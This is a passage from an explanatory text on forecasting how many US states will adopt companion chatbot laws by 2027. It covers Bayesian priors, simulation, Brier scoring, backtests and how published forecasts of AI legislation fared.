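The usual remedy for thin data is partial pooling with older policies. In the version that Kreitzer and Boehmke proposed in 2016, each policy's baseline comes from a common distribution:

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₚ + βx, with αₚ drawn from Normal(μ, σ²)

Here αₚ is the baseline for policy p, μ is the baseline of a typical policy, and σ measures how much policies differ. The estimate for a policy with few observations stays close to μ and moves towards the policy's own record as data accumulate.

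A simple version without predictors can be worked out by hand. A Beta(a, b) distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, roughly as if the forecaster had already seen a adoptions and b refusals. Its average is a/(a + b), and the forecaster updates it by adding new adoptions to a and new refusals to b. The starting distribution is called the prior, and a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every hazard from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Ten of the 44 states at risk adopted a companion chatbot law in 2026, which changes the flat prior to Beta(11, 35), with an average of 23.9 per cent.

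That is slightly above the observed 22.7 per cent, because a flat prior has an average of 50 per cent and pulls the estimate upwards. Past policies give a more realistic prior. If the hazards of comparable policies have mean m and variance v, the matching Beta distribution has:

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1

If comparable policies had an average hazard of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points, then a + b is about 13, so the prior has the same weight as 13 observations. The table shows how the choice of prior changes the forecast.

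| Prior | Hazard for 2027 | Expected total, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 23.9% | 21.1 |
| Invented past policies: 10%, worth 13 observations | 19.8% | 19.5 |
| Historical average: 4.6%, worth 44 observations | 13.7% | 17.2 |

The last row uses the average adoption rate that Boehmke and Skinner found for 1959 to 2009 and gives it as much weight as the whole of 2026. That rate is probably too low, because it includes many policies that had nearly stopped spreading, while ten states have just adopted this one in a single year. A better prior would come from the third-year hazards of SPID policies that had gained about a dozen adopters within two years.

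Mallinson and Jansa note that the pooled SPID data include policies with a single adopter and others that are still spreading. They expect these policies to affect the estimates less than completed cases, which contribute more adoptions.

### Simulating the years ahead

A forecast for more than one year ahead needs a simulation, which has these steps:

1. Draw one value for every coefficient from the joint distribution of the estimates.
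2. Draw whatever all states share, such as the baseline for the year, the template's pass rate and the federal scenario.
3. Calculate the hazard of each state at risk and draw a random number between 0 and 1 for it. The state adopts if the number is below its hazard.
4. Take the adopters out of the risk set and recalculate the border share, the party score and any other peer measures.
5. Go on to the next year, leave out legislatures that don't meet, and repeat the draws of the baseline and the adoptions until the forecast ends.
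6. Run the whole sequence ten thousand times.

Michigan's probability of adopting by 31 December 2027 is the share of runs in which it has adopted by then. The national range is the spread across runs in the number of states that have adopted. With ten thousand runs, the random error in any of these probabilities is at most about one percentage point.

The coefficients should stay the same throughout a run, because an error in one, such as the coefficient on party control, affects every state at once. If the program drew new coefficients for each state, an overestimate for Ohio would cancel an underestimate for Texas, and the range of totals would be too narrow.

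A two-state example shows what the peer measures add. Each state has an adoption hazard of 20 per cent a year, which rises to 40 per cent once the other has adopted.

| By the end of the second year | No peer effect | Peer effect |
|---|---|---|
| A given state has adopted | 36% | 39% |
| Both have adopted | 13% | 19% |
| Neither has adopted | 41% | 41% |

The peer effect barely changes the forecast for either state, but it makes the chance that both adopt about 1.5 times as high. With 38 states, the same effect raises the upper end of the forecast range.

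To forecast a date within the year, a yearly model also needs an assumption about when in the year states adopt. If 2027 follows the seasonal pattern of 2026, a forecast of 21 states by the end of 2027 implies about 20 by 1 July.

### The chatbot forecast for the end of 2027

The twelve-state definition used so far counts ten adoptions in 2026, while Brennen, who also includes "similar" laws, counts fourteen. With a flat prior, his count gives a hazard that follows Beta(15, 31), with an average of 32.6 per cent. If n states are at risk and p is the average hazard, then:

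expected adoptions = np

variance = np(1 − p) × (a + b + n)/(a + b + 1)

By Brennen's count, 34 states are at risk, so the expected number of new adoptions is 34 × 0.326, or 11.1, and the total is about 27. The variance is 7.5 × 80/47, or 12.7, which makes the standard deviation 3.6. The standard deviation would be 2.7 if the hazard were known exactly, so about two-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the hazard with only 44 observations. The last column of the table uses the narrower definition again but allows the hazard to change between years.

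| | Twelve-state definition | Brennen's wider count | Twelve-state definition, changing hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 21.1 | 27.1 | 21.1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Range with at least 80% of the probability | 17–26 | 23–32 | 15–27 |
| Chance of at least 20 states | 65% | 99% | 60% |
| Chance of at least 25 states | 17% | 76% | 25% |

The ranges in the first two columns are too narrow, mainly because they assume that the hazard in 2027 will be the same as in 2026. The hazard rose from 4 to 23 per cent between 2025 and 2026, so there is little reason to expect it to stay the same. In the last column, the 2027 hazard is equally likely to be 12, 24 or 36 per cent. Those three values are a judgment, and the column leaves out the uncertainty from the small sample, so even its range of 15 to 27 is probably a little narrow.

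The formula also treats the states' decisions as independent. The simulation can include events that move many states at once, but the forecaster has to guess how often they happen.

Other problems shift the centre of the forecast without widening its range. The states most inclined to adopt have probably already done so, which suggests fewer adoptions in 2027, although the longer legislative sessions in odd-numbered years suggest more.

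The definition matters more than any of this. Changing it moves the expected total by six states, more than one and a half standard deviations, and raises the chance of at least 25 states from 17 to 76 per cent. Other counts differ too. Gluck and Fryc listed fifteen states with enacted chatbot laws in one edition of their tracker, including Maine, whose law only requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and Utah, whose law also appears on lists of mental health chatbot laws. Without a definition, a forecast of "27 states by the end of 2027" could be right by one count and wrong by another.

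### Writing a question that can be scored

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether Congress would pass a law that substantively regulates AI before 1 January 2026. A bill counted only if it named AI explicitly and created binding requirements, such as mandatory standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, research funding, study committees and provisions that merely define AI did not count. The question also specified who would decide cases its text did not foresee, and on what principle.

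A chatbot question could use the same structure: "Before 1 January 2028, how many US states will have enacted a law requiring companion chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts?" The notes should say that the District of Columbia does not count, that each state counts only once, and that a state still counts if it later repeals its law or a federal statute overrides that law.

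"Enacted" is safer wording for a forecast than "signed by the governor" because some bills become law without a signature, though the latter worked well enough for the first twelve states. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a prediction market on California's 2024 frontier AI bill, had a separate answer for the bill becoming law unsigned, at 6 per cent.

A forecast of a total should include a range as well as a central number. Metaculus' *Before 2026, how many US states will pass legislation regulating deepfakes?* (2024) had a median forecast of 35 states, up from 31 in an earlier snapshot, with even odds that the answer would fall between 26 and 40. Only seven or eight people took part, so the numbers are weak evidence of what a larger crowd would have predicted. The question's title is also too vague to settle a count, because a deepfake law may cover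 election adverts, sexual images or both.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In this invented example, a model forecasts adoption in four states, and one adopts.

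| State | Model's forecast | Adopted? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| B | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| C | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| D | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.055. A forecast of 25 per cent for every state would have scored 0.19, so the model did much better. If B had adopted instead of A, the model would have scored 0.26, worse than the flat forecast. One year of results for four states is therefore too little to show which forecast is better.

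Forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that a state has a 30 per cent chance of adopting, reporting 30 per cent gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting 10 per cent raises it to 0.25, and reporting zero raises it to 0.30.

Logarithmic loss is a common alternative that penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of zero for an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. If Michigan passed a law, an unpenalised logit model would get a very large loss, because it gives the state almost no chance of doing so.

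For the national total, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score for each threshold ("at least 13 states", "at least 14" and so on) and add them up to get the ranked probability score. A forecast centred on 21 scores fairly well if the answer is 23 and badly if it is 35.

### Backtests and the baselines to beat

A model's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of simpler forecasts. One simple forecast applies last year's adoption rate to every state. Another uses the average for similar policies, such as all those that had reached a dozen states in two years. If a model with peer effects and party control can't beat these, the forecaster should use one of them instead.

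The chatbot laws allow one small backtest. At the end of 2025, a forecaster using only that year's rate would have given each of the 44 states at risk a 4 per cent chance of adopting one in 2026. The table compares this with a forecast that gives Democratic trifectas a higher chance, as the party score did at the time, and with two forecasts that use the 2026 total, which nobody knew then.

| Forecast for 2026 | Brier score |
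|---|---|
| 4% for every state | 0.211 |
| 7% for Democratic trifectas, 3% for other states | 0.205 |
| 23% for every state (hindsight) | 0.176 |
| 37% for Democratic trifectas, 17% for other states (hindsight) | 0.159 |

Knowing which states were more likely to adopt improved the score by only 0.006 when the overall level of the hazard was wrong, while knowing that level improved it by 0.035. Diffusion research has mostly focused on which states adopt, but a forecaster in late 2025 would have gained far more from predicting the jump in the hazard.

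The same shared events affect every state in a given year, so one year provides only one sample of those events, however many states it contains. A proper backtest therefore needs many policies. Testing, say, fifty policies at the point when each had about twelve adopters would show how well the method works at the stage the chatbot laws have reached now.

Information from after the forecast date can easily leak into such a test. SPID probably over-represents policies that spread, so a backtest on it may make adoption look faster than it would have seemed at the time. The chatbot test above also has a leak, because its twelve-state definition comes from comparing laws that states passed in 2026.

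Backtests also show whether the ranges are wide enough. If the ranges are meant to contain the true total 80 per cent of the time, about 40 of 50 past totals should fall inside them. If only 28 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the forecaster can widen them until they cover 40. Widening them this way is probably the best available correction for the problems in the 2027 forecast, since it doesn't require listing every source of error.

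### How well such forecasts have done

Few researchers have tested diffusion models on cases the models had not seen. Connor and Clauset did so in a study of which state policies become national law. Their logistic regression on 40 yes-or-no traits barely beat always guessing no. A more flexible random forest did no better, and the five traits that had seemed most important predicted no better than chance on their own.

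Connor and Clauset also tried to predict how many states would adopt a policy before the federal government acted. Among the 81 policies that became national, the number was spread almost evenly from 1 to 49, with an average of about 25. Guessing 25 every time beat every model they tried. They propose that researchers assume a policy trait has no predictive power until a test on unseen cases shows otherwise. They add that the same traits may still matter for whether a particular state adopts a policy.

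The adoption curves did better, but they could miss a sudden burst of laws. States began controlling the ingredients of methamphetamine in 1996, and Congress passed a national law in 2006. A curve fitted to the first five states put 39 per cent of the probability within two years of 2006. A curve fitted to the first ten put only 26 per cent there, because the sixth to tenth states had been slow to act and their dates gave no sign that fifteen more would act in late 2005. The jump in chatbot laws in 2026 was of a similar size.

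In 2018 they also gave recreational marijuana a 36 per cent chance of national legalisation by the end of 2022, and "stand your ground" laws a 42 per cent chance of becoming national. Neither happened, so the forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.17. The marijuana forecast also implies a 72 per cent chance by the end of 2028, which will be a harder test of its accuracy.

Forecasts of individual bills have done much better, particularly once a session has begun. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) used about a million state bills to predict which would reach a debate or vote in the full chamber. The researchers worked at FiscalNote, which sells legislative data.

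| Information used | Accuracy | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| The state's usual outcome only | 68% | 0.60 |
| Bill's title and description | 73% | 0.53 |
| Sponsors | 76% | 0.48 |
| Everything known at introduction | 86% | 0.31 |
| Also later amendments, votes and committee decisions | 94% | 0.16 |

A bill's sponsors and committee were better predictors in the model than its subject. The state also matters. Fewer than 15 per cent of bills reach the floor in Massachusetts and New Jersey, compared with 75 per cent in Colorado and Arkansas. This helps explain why Massachusetts has no companion chatbot law despite introducing so many AI bills.

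These results probably overstate somewhat how well the model would forecast future bills. Eidelman and colleagues used cross-validation, which trains the model on nine-tenths of the bills and tests it on the rest, without requiring that the test bills come later. Reaching the floor is also easier than becoming law. But the gain from later events supports revising the chatbot forecast during the session, as bills clear committees and chambers.

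*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI measures governments adopt. It scored the models on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of adopted and failed measures that a forecast gets right. A language model given the bill scored 0.80, below the 0.86 of a baseline that used only the jurisdiction. Adding a dated list of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89, slightly above the baseline. A version in which several AI agents played the people and organisations involved reached 0.96, but Le and colleagues treat that score as contaminated by knowledge of the outcomes.

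They could not run a test completely free of such leaks. A law counts as adopted on the day it passes, but a bill counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, up to two years later. They found only three measures that had clearly failed after September 2021, when their main model's training data ends. That model is also very old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

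In Le and colleagues' records, 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015 became law, a base rate of 2.5 per cent. The true rate is slightly higher because some of the bills are still pending. Both rates are per bill and don't measure the chance that Congress passes any AI law.

Public forecasts about AI legislation are still few, but some have resolved. RAND's forecasters put the chance of a federal law at 1 per cent when their question closed, and Congress did not pass one. Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, Manifold's market put the chance of a veto at 77 per cent, and he vetoed it. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), forecasters at one point put the chance of New York's frontier AI bill becoming law by 7 February 2026 at 59 per cent, up from 31 per cent a day earlier. The governor signed it in December 2025.

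| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law before 2026 (RAND) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Veto of SB 1047 (Manifold) | 77% | Yes | 0.05 |
| RAISE Act becomes law (Good Judgment Open) | 59% | Yes | 0.17 |
| The same, one day earlier | 31% | Yes | 0.47 |

The table is a weak test, even though all of the forecasts ended up on the right side of 50 per cent. The federal forecast is the last one before the question closed, when little could still change. The New York score depends heavily on which day's forecast is used. A fair comparison fixes the dates in advance, for example by scoring each forecaster's prediction on the first day of every month.

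The veto also shows how much a forecast depends on the comparison class. In an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant defended a 15 per cent base rate for vetoes and wanted evidence for anything higher, while the market gave roughly even odds. A forecast of 15 per cent would have scored 0.72. One veto doesn't show that the base rate was wrong. But Nancy Pelosi, a senior member of the governor's own party, opposed this bill, and most bills that reach a governor don't face that kind of opposition. The veto rate for controversial bills would probably have been a better starting point.

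A prediction made without a probability can't be scored, even if it proves correct. Brennen notes that his centre's 2025 report predicted that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026, and legislators then introduced more than 100 bills. Because the report gave no probability, its prediction can't be compared with a forecast that gave the same outcome a 60 or 95 per cent chance. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by recording 68 dated predictions about pending measures, which they will score after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.
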